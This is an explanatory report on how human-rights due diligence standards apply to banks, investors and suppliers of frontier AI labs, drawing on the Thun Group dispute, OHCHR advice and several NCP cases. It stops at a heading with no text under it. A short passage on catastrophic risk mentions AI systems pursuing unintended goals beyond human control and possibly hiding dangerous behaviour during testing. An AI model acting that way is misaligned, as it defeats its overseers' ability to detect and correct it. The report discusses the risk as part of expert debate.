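# Human-rights due diligence by the financiers and suppliers of frontier AI

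## What do the human-rights standards ask of companies, and who finances and supplies frontier AI?

Human-rights due diligence is a continuing process by which a company finds out how its business harms or could harm people's rights, and acts on what it finds. Two international standards describe the process. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (UNGPs) are 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises are recommendations from governments to companies that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy economies, last updated in 2023. Both standards cover companies that do harm and companies that do business with them. They therefore apply to the banks, investors, cloud providers and chipmakers that serve frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models,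 such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### The three pillars

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) came out of the work of John Ruggie, a political scientist who was then the UN Secretary-General's special representative on the subject. They have three pillars. The first is the duty of states to protect people against abuse by third parties, including companies, through policy, legislation, regulation and the courts. The second is the responsibility of companies to respect human rights. The third is access to remedy for people whose rights a company has harmed, through courts, government complaints offices or the company's own grievance procedure.

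The second pillar matters most for financiers and suppliers. It covers every company, whatever its size, sector or ownership, so a bank or a chip designer has the same basic responsibility as a mining company. That responsibility holds even where a state neglects its own duty, and obeying national law is not enough to meet it. The rights it covers are, at a minimum, those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the two UN covenants that turned the Declaration into treaty law, and the International Labour Organization's core labour principles. These rights include the right to life.

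### Cause, contribute, directly linked

Most of the later argument depends on a distinction in Principle 13 of the UNGPs. Under the UNGPs, an adverse impact is an actual or potential effect that removes or reduces a person's ability to enjoy a human right. A company should avoid causing or contributing to such impacts through its own activities, and should address them when they occur. If it has neither caused nor contributed to the harm, but a business relationship links the harm directly to its operations, products or services, it should still try to prevent or mitigate it. "Activities" include omissions, so a company can contribute by failing to act.

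A simple example shows the three tiers. A dye works that empties its vats into a river causes harm to the people who drink from it. A clothing brand contributes to that harm if it halves its delivery times, knowing that the works can keep up only by skipping its water treatment. A shop that stocks the brand's shirts, and had no part in either decision, is directly linked to the harm through its supply chain.

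Principle 17 describes due diligence as a process in which a company assesses its actual and potential impacts, builds the findings into its decisions, tracks whether its response works, and tells outsiders what it is doing. The process should cover all three tiers and grow more elaborate with the size of the company and the risk of severe harm. It should continue for as long as the business does, because the risks change. According to the UN's commentary, a company may do this within its ordinary risk management, provided that it considers risks to rights-holders as well as risks to itself. These risks can differ greatly for a lender, because a loan with ample collateral and near-certain repayment can still pay for something dangerous to third parties.

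Due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new relationship, because the terms of the contract can raise or lower the risk. A company with too many business partners to examine one by one should start where the risk to people is greatest. Carrying out due diligence does not automatically protect a company from legal liability if harm follows.

Principle 19 covers how a company should act on its findings. Someone with the right level of authority should be responsible for the problem, with a matching budget and internal oversight. The company's response should depend on its tier and its leverage, meaning its ability to change another party's harmful conduct. The directly linked tier is the hardest to apply, and the United Nations commentary lists four considerations for it: how much leverage the company has, how crucial the relationship is to the company, how severe the harm is,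 and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people. A company should use the leverage it has and, if that isn't enough, try to gain more, for instance by offering incentives or acting with others. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, known as disengagement. A company that stays should be able to show its continuing efforts and should accept the reputational, financial or legal consequences.

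Principle 22 covers remedy once harm has occurred. A company that finds it has caused or contributed to an adverse impact should provide a remedy or cooperate in one. A company that is only directly linked to the impact may take part in the remedy, but the principle does not require it to provide one.

| Tier | The company's part in the harm | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | Stop or prevent the harm, and remedy any that has occurred |
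| Contribute | It produces the harm together with others, or facilitates or encourages another party to do so | Stop or prevent its own share, use its leverage to reduce the rest, and help to remedy the harm |
| Directly linked | It neither caused nor contributed, but a business relationship connects its operations, products or services to the harm | Use its leverage, or build more; it has no duty to provide remedy |

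The duty to help remedy the harm done to victims begins at the step between the second row and the third, so money is at stake there. That is why banks have argued so hard over whether a loan can ever count as contributing to harm.

Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address every impact at once should begin with the most severe and with those that delay would make irreversible. Severity depends on how grave the harm is (scale), how many people it reaches (scope), and how far anyone can undo it (irremediability), and is relative to the other impacts the same company has found. Under the commentary to the OECD Guidelines, companies rank risks by severity and likelihood together. The two rules give much the same order for most harms, but they can rank a harm differently if it would be enormous but many people think it improbable.

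### The OECD Guidelines and the complaints offices

Governments adopted the OECD Guidelines in 1976, before the UNGPs existed, and have revised them several times since. According to the glossary in the OECD's AI guidance, the UN drafted the UNGPs alongside the 2011 revision of the Guidelines, and the two share one concept of due diligence. The current Guidelines (OECD, 2023) set out the three tiers in a chapter on human rights and again in a general chapter that extends them to other subjects, including the environment, bribery, consumer protection and technology. The technology chapter expressly covers financing and selling technology as well as developing it.

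Two clarifications in the OECD (2023) commentary bear directly on financiers and suppliers. First, business relationships include those with investee companies and clients, as well as suppliers and joint-venture partners, and can extend beyond the immediate contract. Second, a contribution to harm must be "substantial", which means that the activity causes, facilitates or incentivises another party's harm and is more than minor or trivial. A company can move between tiers as events unfold, depending in part on how well it has acted on the risks it identified.

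Neither instrument is binding law for companies. The UN text is not a treaty, and it expressly states that it creates no new obligations in international law. Ruggie annexed it to his final report to the Human Rights Council, which endorsed it by resolution. The OECD describes observance of its Guidelines as "voluntary and not legally enforceable". Governments that adhere to the Guidelines, however, have made a binding commitment to further their effectiveness, as OECD Watch's *OECD Guidelines*, a civil-society guide to the instrument, also stresses. Several legislatures, including the European Union's, have turned parts of these standards into domestic law, though with limits on which companies they cover.

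Governments' main obligation is to run a National Contact Point (NCP), an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints under them. Any individual or organisation can complain about a company's conduct anywhere in the world to the NCP of a country where the company operates or is based. The NCP offers conciliation or mediation and must publish a final statement, which may contain recommendations. It cannot impose penalties, so it relies on publicity and on whatever the parties agree to.

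In February 2026 the OECD applied this scheme to AI in its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, released at the India AI Impact Summit (AusNCP, the Australian contact point, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, 2026). The guidance sorts companies into three groups by what they do. Group 1 supplies the inputs to AI development, including data, code, computing and cloud services, hardware such as semiconductors, and capital, for which the OECD names financial institutions and venture capital. Group 2 designs, builds, tests, deploys and operates AI systems. Group 3 uses them in its own business. A company that fits several groups should adapt its due diligence accordingly. All three groups should follow the same six steps, from adopting a policy to providing remedy, but the OECD concedes that most of its examples concern Group 2. At the scoping stage, for example, it gives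 developers six practical suggestions and input suppliers two, which are to identify which business partners develop AI systems and to gain an initial understanding of what those systems are. OECD Watch thought the guidance useful but regretted that the final text does not identify the many human and environmental risks of AI (*New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*).

### Who pays for the frontier labs, and who equips them

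The best evidence on who finances and supplies frontier AI is recent, and it is much clearer for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, than for its rivals. On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. It would be the first standalone frontier lab to list. OpenAI has put its own listing off until next year, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company, so a pension fund or index fund that holds Alphabet shares is already financing a frontier lab.

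Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports from the filing that Anthropic has raised $141.1 billion since its founding and held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026. The largest sums come from strategic investors, companies that invest in a lab partly because they also trade with it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, while Google has committed up to $40 billion. In November 2025, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia announced investments in Anthropic of up to $5 billion and up to $10 billion respectively. Microsoft is also a strategic investor in OpenAI and held about 27% of it after a restructuring in October 2025.

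Venture firms and institutional investors also finance frontier AI. Anthropic's September 2025 funding round included the venture firms ICONIQ and Lightspeed, the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar, and a Canadian teachers' pension fund. Anthropic could next raise about $100 billion by selling shares to the public. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley lead the more than 20 banks underwriting the sale. Unlike lenders, underwriters sell the shares to investors for a fee.

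Lending is hard to separate from ownership. Much of Anthropic's financing has come through convertible notes, which are loans that the investor can exchange for shares, so a lender may later become a shareholder. Some lenders are also suppliers. The chip company Broadcom holds notes worth $42 billion that cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

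Computing power is Anthropic's biggest expense. The Hindustan Times reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first six months of 2026, almost four times the $2.33 billion it spent in the same period of 2025. Anthropic has committed to spend far more, but estimates of the total differ. Daily Sabah reports more than $500 billion with six partners over a decade, Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) adds up the named contracts to roughly $637 billion, and Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts the commitments at about $800 billion. The estimates may differ because they treat upper limits and overlapping agreements differently. Even the lowest is more than three times what Anthropic has ever raised, and many portions of the contracts are non-cancellable or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity.

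The suppliers in Kahawatungu's count are Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Broadcom and the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda. SpaceXAI develops the Grok models, so one frontier lab is renting computing capacity from another. Several of these companies appear more than once on the map.

| Company | Money provided to Anthropic | What it sells to Anthropic | Other roles |
|---|---|---|---|
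| Amazon | At least $13bn invested, up to $20bn more agreed | Cloud computing, at least $110bn committed | Resells Claude and competes with it |
| Google | Up to $40bn committed | Cloud computing, about $114.5bn committed | Resells Claude and competes with it |
| Microsoft | Up to $5bn announced | Cloud computing, $44.9bn committed | Resells Claude and competes with it; shareholder in OpenAI |
| Broadcom | $42bn in notes | Chips | Creditor |

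Commentators call the pattern circular financing, because part of what an investor puts into the lab comes back as payment for the investor's cloud services. The overlap makes it harder to determine a company's tier for due diligence. Google is a shareholder, a supplier of computing, a distributor and a rival developer, and its involvement in a given harm might differ in each role. The overlap may also add to its leverage, since a company that provides both capital and computing can set conditions in more than one contract.

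How much influence financiers have over the labs is uncertain. Financiers attach conditions, and Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%. After the listing, Anthropic's seven co-founders will together direct a single share that carries 50.1% of the voting power on key matters, and an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Daily Sabah notes that this arrangement could limit public shareholders' influence, while Anthropic says that reducing AI's risks requires control in fewer hands. A new shareholder in Anthropic would therefore have little power to direct the company. A large cloud supplier might have no votes but still control something the lab cannot easily replace.

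### What catastrophic AI risk means

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI systems, misused or acting outside human control, cause death or lasting harm on the scale of a society or of humanity. Misuse means people use a system to cause such harm, for example by designing a biological weapon or attacking a country's infrastructure. Loss of control means a system pursues goals its developers did not intend and nobody manages to stop it. Some risk frameworks the OECD draws on already treat uses connected with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm as potentially high-risk.

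Anthropic tells investors about both possibilities. Mint quotes its prospectus as warning that AI could lead to new bioweapons and evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". The passage is weak evidence of how likely these events are, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits. Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger very seriously, complains that the filing plays it down. The passage is stronger evidence that financiers have been warned, because a bank or fund that has read it would find it difficult to claim that nobody had raised the subject.

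Experts disagree widely about the odds of an AI catastrophe. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, though most thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an exceptional record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. Both exercises predate today's models, and nobody can check such numbers against a track record.

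Some researchers doubt that present methods will produce systems able to outmanoeuvre people. Others expect such systems but think developers will notice dangerous behaviour in weaker versions and correct it in time. More worried researchers reply that a capable system might hide that behaviour during testing, or that competition will leave too little time for corrections. The risk of misuse depends largely on whether the hard part of building a weapon is the knowledge, which an AI model can supply, or the materials and laboratory skill, which it cannot supply as easily.

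## Can a financier contribute to harm, or only be linked to it?

In 2017 a group of large banks argued with John Ruggie, UN bodies and dozens of campaigning organisations about whether a bank contributes to the harm its client does to people or is only directly linked to it. Only a bank that contributed has a duty to help remedy the harm. The dispute was not about AI, and its examples are mostly roads, plantations and other physical projects, but the arguments apply to any borrower, including a frontier lab.

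### The banks' argument

The Thun Group is an informal group of banks that has met since 2011 to discuss the UNGPs. Its *Discussion Paper for Banks on Implications of Principles 16–21* (2013) covered policy commitments, due diligence and reporting, but not Principle 22, on remedy. The banks recommended different checks for retail banking, investment banking and asset management. They also warned that banks often have much less leverage over clients than the public believes, and that in a competitive market a bank's only decision may be whether to do the business at all.

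BankTrack, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on what banks finance, welcomed the paper. Damiano de Felice, then a researcher at the London School of Economics, was more critical in *Banks and human rights* (2014). He saw several good features in the banks' paper but objected that they had avoided the issue of access to remedy and played down engagement with the people affected.

Eleven banks, including Barclays, Deutsche Bank, JPMorgan and UBS, endorsed the January 2017 *Discussion Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13 & 17*. Part (a) of Principle 13 covers harm that companies cause or contribute to "through their own activities", and part (b) covers harm to which they are directly linked. The paper argued that harm from a client's operations does not occur as part of the bank's own activities, so part (a) would generally not apply. Part (a) would matter mainly for how a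 bank treats its own employees.

The banks also argued that a bank's decisions may influence the client, but the client is the one that harms people, so the bank's checks establish no causal link to the victims. They said responsibility should not shift from the company that does the damage to its lender, and that refusing a deal will not necessarily stop the abuse. They accepted that poor due diligence could amount to a failure to respect human rights, but denied that it could change the bank's connection to the harm or make the bank responsible for it.

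The banks proposed replacing the line between contribution and linkage with a scale of "proximity", which depends on the financial product. A loan for a particular asset, such as a toll road, puts the bank in high proximity to harm at that asset. So does a general corporate loan to a client whose harmful conduct runs through all its operations. If the harm occurs at one subsidiary and the bank has lent to the parent company for general purposes, proximity is low. If the bank has lent to a different subsidiary, there is no link. Most corporate and investment banking takes place at the level of the whole company, so this scheme would place many loans at the low end of the scale or outside it.

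The distinction mattered in practice because the banks said remedy "does not apply" to a bank that is only directly linked to harm. BankTrack pointed out that the bank did not contribute to the harm in any of the banks' seven hypothetical cases.

### The objections

In February 2017 BankTrack coordinated an open letter, *Significant concerns regarding Thun Group discussion paper* (2017), whose signatories included Oxfam, Greenpeace and Amnesty International's Dutch section. The signatories accused the banks of ignoring existing advice. In 2013 the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), which gives interpretive advice on the UNGPs, had told an OECD working party that a financier can contribute to harm, for instance by funding a project that will displace many people without safeguards. The UN's guide to the corporate responsibility to respect human rights also describes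 a company that lends vehicles to security forces, who use them to reach villages and commit atrocities. The signatories saw no conceptual difference between lending vehicles and lending money.

The comparison works well for a loan that pays for a specific project, but less well for a general corporate loan, because the client can spend the money anywhere in its business and the lender may not know which activity it has paid for.

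The signatories argued that the banks had confused victims' right to seek a remedy, which always holds, with a company's duty to provide one, which depends on whether it caused the harm, contributed to it or was only linked to it. Under Principle 29, companies should also set up or join complaints procedures for people they may harm, and this is not limited to harm they caused or contributed to.

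Ruggie (2017), who drafted the principles, wrote in *Comments on Thun Group of Banks Discussion Paper* that the banks' reading had "no basis in the UNGPs". The banks had treated contribution as part of causation, which removed the distinction that matters most to a bank, between contributing to a client's harm and merely being linked to it. He described a continuum between the two. A bank's place on it depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, what it knew or should have known, and how good its efforts to reduce the harm were.

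Ruggie also rejected proximity, a term that appears nowhere in the UNGPs. He gave the example of a general corporate loan to a private prison company facing allegations of severe abuse. The banks' scheme tends to call for less scrutiny of this kind of loan, but Ruggie thought it called for a deep investigation and strict conditions, and that a bank which lent without either would be "squarely in 'contribution' territory". He also noticed that the hypothetical banks in the seven cases gathered information, pressed their clients and sometimes walked away, much as a bank would if it feared that inaction could count as contribution.

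Some lawyers, like the banks, wanted firmer boundaries. In a paper, the law firm Debevoise rejected the idea of a continuum and argued that linkage requires a relationship of mutual commercial benefit. Ruggie replied in a March 2017 letter that this requirement would exclude cases companies have already had to deal with, such as police protecting a company's site in their public role.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, the expert body that promotes the UNGPs, asked the banks to revise the paper. According to BankTrack's *Leading banks under fire for misrepresenting human rights responsibilities* (2017), the Working Group also said that anyone who interprets the principles for one industry should consult outsiders and let them review the result. This objection is more about who has the authority to interpret the principles than about the paper's content, and it would apply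 equally to a guide that AI investors wrote for themselves.

The banks' public reply, *Thun Group responds to concerns raised about its discussion paper* (2017), thanked the critics and called their comments a valuable part of the dialogue. BankTrack was unimpressed because the group had promised a strategy for engaging with outsiders in 2014 but had not produced one. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the banks discussed the paper with outside guests at their annual meeting in June and agreed to clarify it.

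### OHCHR's advice

BankTrack asked OHCHR whether a bank can contribute to harm or only be linked to it, in *Responsibilities of private sector banks under UN Guiding Principles* (2017). OHCHR replied in June 2017 with the fullest account yet of how a bank comes to contribute to harm.

The banks had based their case on the phrase "own activities". OHCHR advised that a bank's own activities include its actions, decisions and omissions involving third parties, such as providing a loan to a client. Part (a) of Principle 13 can therefore apply to lending. But a lender contributes to harm only if there is also an element of causality, meaning that it influenced the client in a way that made the harm more likely.

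A bank can contribute to harm by incentivising it or by facilitating it. It incentivises harm when a specific decision it makes gives the client a reason to act harmfully. It facilitates harm when it adds to the conditions that make the harm possible. OHCHR said that lending is not in itself facilitation, but that a bank does facilitate harm if it knew, or should have known, of a human-rights risk in a particular client or project and did nothing to require, encourage or help the client to deal with it.

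| What the bank does | Tier, according to OHCHR |
|---|---|
| Discriminates against women or racial minorities when it hires | Cause |
| Advises a client to cut costs on a project, although the cuts make it much more likely that nearby communities lose their livelihoods | Contribute, by incentivising |
| Finances infrastructure with clear risks of forced displacement, which it knew or should have known about, and takes no steps to have the client reduce them | Contribute, by facilitating |
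| Knows of a risk in a project and takes reasonable steps to prevent or reduce it | Directly linked |
| Finances a project in which the client breaks agreed standards and endangers its workers | Directly linked, with a duty to use its leverage once it finds out |

For OHCHR, whether a bank contributes to harm depends largely on the bank's conduct. Suppose two banks lend equal sums to the same dam, and families lose their homes to it. If one bank pressed for a resettlement plan and the other never looked into the risk, only the second contributed to the harm. OHCHR defended this result by arguing that if the outcome decided the matter, a bank would contribute to every harm associated with its loans, however hard it had tried to prevent them. OHCHR did not think that a reasonable standard. A bank also can't avoid contributing by failing to ask about risks, because the test includes what it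 "should have known".

OHCHR, like Ruggie, described a continuum, so a bank can move from being linked to a client's abuse to contributing to it while the loan is outstanding. If a bank that starts out directly linked learns of the abuse and keeps failing to take reasonable steps, it could eventually count as facilitating the abuse. Those steps include raising the matter with the client's board, recruiting other lenders or making further money conditional on a correction. OHCHR did not say how long this shift takes, or how many unsuccessful attempts would be enough to keep a bank in the linked tier.

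Leverage matters less to whether a bank is involved in a harm than the banks' first paper might suggest. A bank with no influence over its client may still be involved, because leverage affects what the bank can do about the harm, not whether it is connected to it. But the harm must be linked to the loan itself, so a bank is not directly linked to everything a client does just because it has that client.

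The banks' argument about causation is still serious. If the careless bank's client would have ignored any warning and evicted the families anyway, it is hard to say that the bank's silence made the evictions more likely. OHCHR dealt with this by treating inaction as creating a "facilitating environment", a looser idea of causality than a court would normally use. This looser idea is easier to accept in an instrument that creates no legal liability. It may also be the only workable approach, since nobody can know how a client would have responded to pressure that the bank never applied.

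### Who pays for the remedy

OHCHR's view of remedy should reassure lenders somewhat. The client keeps its own responsibilities whatever the bank has done, and the company most directly involved in the harm should bear the main burden. A bank that contributed to the harm should provide a remedy appropriate to its share of the responsibility. OHCHR offered no formula for that share, which the parties should settle case by case, with a mediator or a court if they cannot agree.

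If a client is already compensating people, the bank usually does best to cooperate with that process rather than start another. If the client refuses to compensate them, the bank should use its leverage, for example by withholding further funding, and should still remedy its own share of the harm. It need not pay for everything just because it is the only party willing to pay, since that would reward the others for denying responsibility. A remedy can also be an apology or changes that prevent the harm from happening again.

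This scheme has a large gap, because contribution has a fairly clear meaning but no one enforces it outside the courts. Under Principle 22, a bank has a duty to provide remedy when it recognises for itself that it has caused or contributed to the harm. If it contests the claim, it should cooperate in good faith with legitimate proceedings, but it need not provide remedy until a court or another binding process obliges it to.

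### What the banks conceded

The revised *Paper on the Implications of UN Guiding Principles 13b & 17* appeared in December 2017. In it, the banks accepted that financial products and services may "under exceptional circumstances reach the level of contribution". They withdrew the statement that remedy does not apply and wrote, as the UN commentary does, that a directly linked bank may take a role in remedy but does not have to provide it. They kept the concept of proximity but explained that it describes a financial product's characteristics and should not be confused with leverage.

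The banks did not say what the exceptional circumstances were. They limited the revision to direct linkage, on the ground that a bank with sound due diligence will mostly be linked to harm rather than contribute to it. OHCHR would largely agree. But the banks also set aside cases in which a bank does no due diligence at all, which are the clearest cases of contribution under OHCHR's test. They now held that insufficient due diligence "does not generally change" a bank's proximity to the harm, adding the word "generally" in the revision.

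The banks gave up the general claim but kept most of its practical effect. They and OHCHR still disagree about how often lenders contribute to harm. The banks treat contribution through lending as a rare exception, while OHCHR holds that it occurs whenever a lender neglects a risk it should have seen and the neglect has more than a trivial effect on the client. Leitz (2018), the Thun Group's convener, replied to campaigners in April 2018 that the group considers the advice of human-rights experts in its work (*Thun Group response to civil society letter*).

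### How large must a contribution be?

The OECD Guidelines require a contribution to be "substantial". The UNGPs have no equivalent rule, which could matter to small lenders, but OHCHR concluded in a footnote that the difference has little practical effect. Under the UNGPs, a bank contributes to an abuse only if its conduct affected the client enough to make the abuse happen or become more likely, so a trivial effect fails that test too.

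The two tests still treat a modest effect differently. A bank that supplies 3% of a syndicated loan (one that several banks fund together), and never asks about a known risk, has probably had some influence on the borrower. Under the UNGPs, it may have contributed to the harm and owe a small share of the remedy, because OHCHR treats the level of contribution as relevant to how much each company owes. Under the Guidelines, the bank could argue that its part was too minor to count. The answer depends on whether "substantial" refers to the bank's share of the money or to the effect of its conduct. The OECD's definition supports the second reading, because it covers activities that cause, facilitate or incentivise another party's harm. On that reading, a small lender that demanded and got reckless cost cuts would have contributed substantially, while a large lender that insisted on safeguards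 might not have contributed at all.

### ANZ and Phnom Penh Sugar

One complaint about a bank shows how these ideas work in practice. In October 2014 two organisations, Equitable Cambodia and Inclusive Development International, complained to the Australian NCP about ANZ, one of Australia's largest banks. They acted for 681 Cambodian families, who said that the company Phnom Penh Sugar had seized their land for a plantation and refinery. ANZ's Cambodian subsidiary had helped to finance the project. The families described forced evictions, destroyed crops and intimidation. The company had repaid the loan a few months before the complaint, so ANZ could no longer threaten to withhold money. (Both organisations later signed the open letter to the Thun Group, of which ANZ was not a member.)

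In 2018, the NCP found it difficult to reconcile ANZ's decision to take on the company with the bank's own policies, because the risks would probably have been easy to see. It recommended that ANZ strengthen compliance with its own standards and set up a grievance mechanism. An NCP cannot order compensation, and at that point the families had received nothing from the bank. In February 2020, after further talks, ANZ agreed to give the affected families the gross profit it had earned on the loan and acknowledged that its due diligence had been inadequate.

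Under the banks' original theory, ANZ would have been directly linked to the evictions, with high proximity because the loan financed a particular project, but it would have owed no remedy. OHCHR's test suggests instead that ANZ contributed to the harm. The NCP found that the risks were apparent, which comes close to finding that the bank should have known about them, and a lender that should have known and did not act adequately is hard to classify as only linked. ANZ's payment also fits OHCHR's account better than the banks'.

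The case does not prove the point, since a settlement is not a ruling and ANZ may have paid to end the bad publicity. The sum was also an odd measure of responsibility because it reflected what the bank had gained, whereas OHCHR would look at the bank's share in the harm to the families. The families waited more than five years from the complaint to the agreement, even though they could point to a particular loan and particular fields.

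### Lending to an AI lab

The banks' proximity scale can rate loans differently even when the danger from the models is the same. A standalone lab such as Anthropic is one business built around one family of models, so a general loan to it resembles the case in which harm runs through all the client's operations, and proximity would be high. A general loan to Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, would have low proximity to harm from the same kind of model, and a loan to another Alphabet subsidiary would have none. Ruggie's approach, which is to assess the risk first and then what the lender did about it, avoids this anomaly, but it leaves the lender to Alphabet with the harder job of finding out what the money supports.

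Knowledge would probably be the easiest element to establish, given the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. A lender could still object that OHCHR's displacement example involves *clear* risks, while experts disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely. Nobody involved in the Thun dispute considered a risk of this kind. But due diligence under the UNGPs covers potential as well as actual harm, and a bank can have reason to ask the borrower about a harm it does not think probable. The disagreement about probability seems to affect how much the lender should do more than whether it may do nothing.

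Lack of causation is a much better defence. Anthropic already has so much cash that a bank lending it another billion dollars could plausibly say the loan did not change how the company trains or tests its models. Refusing the loan might have changed nothing either. If OHCHR excludes trivial effects, many lenders could each have an effect too small to count while together funding the whole enterprise.

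The defence is weaker where the financier sets terms. OHCHR's category of incentivising harm depends on a specific decision, not on the size of the loan. Google, for example, can tie part of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Such targets are ordinary in business and would not by themselves make the financier a contributor. It could become one if a target made the lab more likely to release a model before finishing its safety tests, and the financier should have foreseen this. A loan agreement that released money only if the lab launched a new model by a fixed date would be closer still to the advice on cost-cutting.

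The Thun Group itself observed that a bank's influence is greatest between the start of due diligence and the completion of the deal, and that underwriters may have little or no contact with the client afterwards. A bank that underwrites a lab's sale of shares to the public therefore has little chance to correct an early failure by engaging with the lab over the following years, as a long-term lender might. To avoid the charge of facilitating harm through inaction, it has to ask about human-rights risks before the sale.

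## What must a minority shareholder, a lender or an index fund answer for?

The dispute over bank loans did not cover shareholders. A bank sets the terms of a loan and gives the money to its client. A pension fund that buys shares on a stock exchange pays the previous owner, not the company. An index fund doesn't choose its shares, because it copies a list that another firm compiles. These differences make it harder to argue that an investor contributed to a company's harm, but OHCHR and several NCPs have held that investors still bear responsibility.

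### Small shareholdings

The leading case concerns a steelworks that POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, planned to build in the Indian state of Odisha. Campaigners claimed that it would displace more than 20,000 people, according to the Norwegian NCP. In October 2012 four organisations complained to the South Korean, Dutch and Norwegian NCPs about POSCO and two of its investors. These were the Dutch pension fund ABP, with its manager APG, and Norges Bank Investment Management (NBIM), the part of Norway's central bank that runs the country's oil fund. The oil fund was then worth about $650 billion and owned 0.9% of POSCO.

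NBIM argued that the OECD Guidelines do not apply to minority shareholders. The central bank later put this more carefully in a letter to the OECD, accepting that the Guidelines apply to the companies the fund invests in but saying that they generally do not govern a small shareholder's relationship with those companies. It also asked for a separate assessment of how the Guidelines should work in finance. The argument has some force, since the owner of 0.9% of a company cannot direct it, and a fund that owns a little of almost everything cannot study each holding closely.

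In an April 2013 letter to SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, OHCHR said that the UNGPs apply to all companies regardless of sector, although they do not explicitly mention institutional investors (Social Watch's *The Call to Stop Corporate Human Rights Abuses*). It also found nothing in the text that limits the principles to investors with majority holdings.

In November 2013 OHCHR wrote to the OECD's working party on responsible business conduct about a related misunderstanding. Many financial institutions had described themselves as only "indirectly linked" to harm by their clients and concluded that the standards might not cover them. According to BankTrack's *OECD releases letters clarifying banks' human rights responsibilities* (2014), OHCHR replied that a direct link either exists or does not, and that one can arise through investee companies as well as clients. Roel Nieuwenkamp,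 who had chaired the negotiations on the 2011 Guidelines, agreed in a note that the OECD (2014) published. He wrote that negotiators had added the word "directly" to exclude extremely loose associations and never meant to create a weaker kind of link. He also wrote that having little leverage does not exempt an institution, as OHCHR later told the banks.

Nieuwenkamp also conceded that the negotiators had run out of time to discuss examples from finance. Everyone understood that the Guidelines covered the sector, but nobody had worked out what they required of it. So NBIM's complaint about the lack of detail was reasonable, even if its claim to be exempt was weak.

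The Norwegian NCP's *Final Statement* (2013) found that NBIM had refused to cooperate with the NCP, declining mediation and refusing to answer 32 written questions. It also found that NBIM had no strategy for responding to human-rights risks at the companies it held shares in, except for child labour. The NCP expected NBIM to identify which risks were common in which industries and to have a plan for dealing with them, but not to research every company before buying its shares. NBIM could decline to buy or seek conditions before investing, and could talk to management, propose resolutions or threaten to sell afterwards.

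NBIM's *Complaint regarding POSCO* objects that the Norwegian NCP should have waited for the South Korean NCP to deal with the complaint against POSCO itself. That objection would have been strong if the Norwegian NCP had held the fund responsible for evictions in Odisha. But the NCP examined only how the fund handled human-rights risks, not what POSCO had done there. An investor can lack a plan for such risks whether or not a particular allegation is true, so AI investors could fail the same test before any catastrophe occurred. APG, by contrast, accepted the Dutch NCP's offer of dialogue and contacted both POSCO and the complainants.

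The OECD working party settled the general question in March 2014, when it approved *Scope and application of 'business relationships' in the financial sector* (Gillard, Bijelic and van Lindert, 2014). The note concludes that a minority shareholding can "in principle" be a business relationship under the Guidelines. It also points out that the Guidelines deliberately avoid words such as "violation" and "breach" because companies follow them voluntarily. The Norwegian NCP had used both words about NBIM, which made its finding sound more like a court judgment than it was.

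### Owners, shareholders and lenders

A larger stake can move an investor from being linked to a company's harm to contributing to it. *Due diligence in the financial sector* (Gillard, Bijelic and van Lindert, 2014), which does not represent the OECD's official view, suggests one could argue that an investor with a majority or controlling stake might contribute to a company's harm, because its stake supports and maintains what the company does. The argument is stronger if the investor appoints directors. The OECD's 2017 paper on institutional investors similarly treats minority shareholders as normally linked to harm, but says an investor with significant managerial control may contribute to it.

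In 2019, Korean and Indonesian organisations complained to the Korean NCP about a palm-oil plantation in Papua, in eastern Indonesia. They said the business had cleared forest and damaged the water supply of nearby communities. Their complaint named POSCO International, which controlled the plantation company and was a trading company in the same group as the steelmaker POSCO. It also named South Korea's National Pension Service, which held shares in POSCO International, and the Export-Import Bank of Korea, which had financed the business.

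If the allegations were true, the three would not belong in the same tier. POSCO International controlled the plantation's operator and could have ordered it to change its methods, so it would be hard to treat POSCO as merely linked. The pension service would normally be directly linked, because it could vote and complain but not give orders. The bank's position would depend on what the loan paid for, what the bank knew about the risks and what it asked the borrower to do. A complaint against all three can still make sense, because the owner can stop the harm and the others can put pressure on the owner.

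### Shares held for clients

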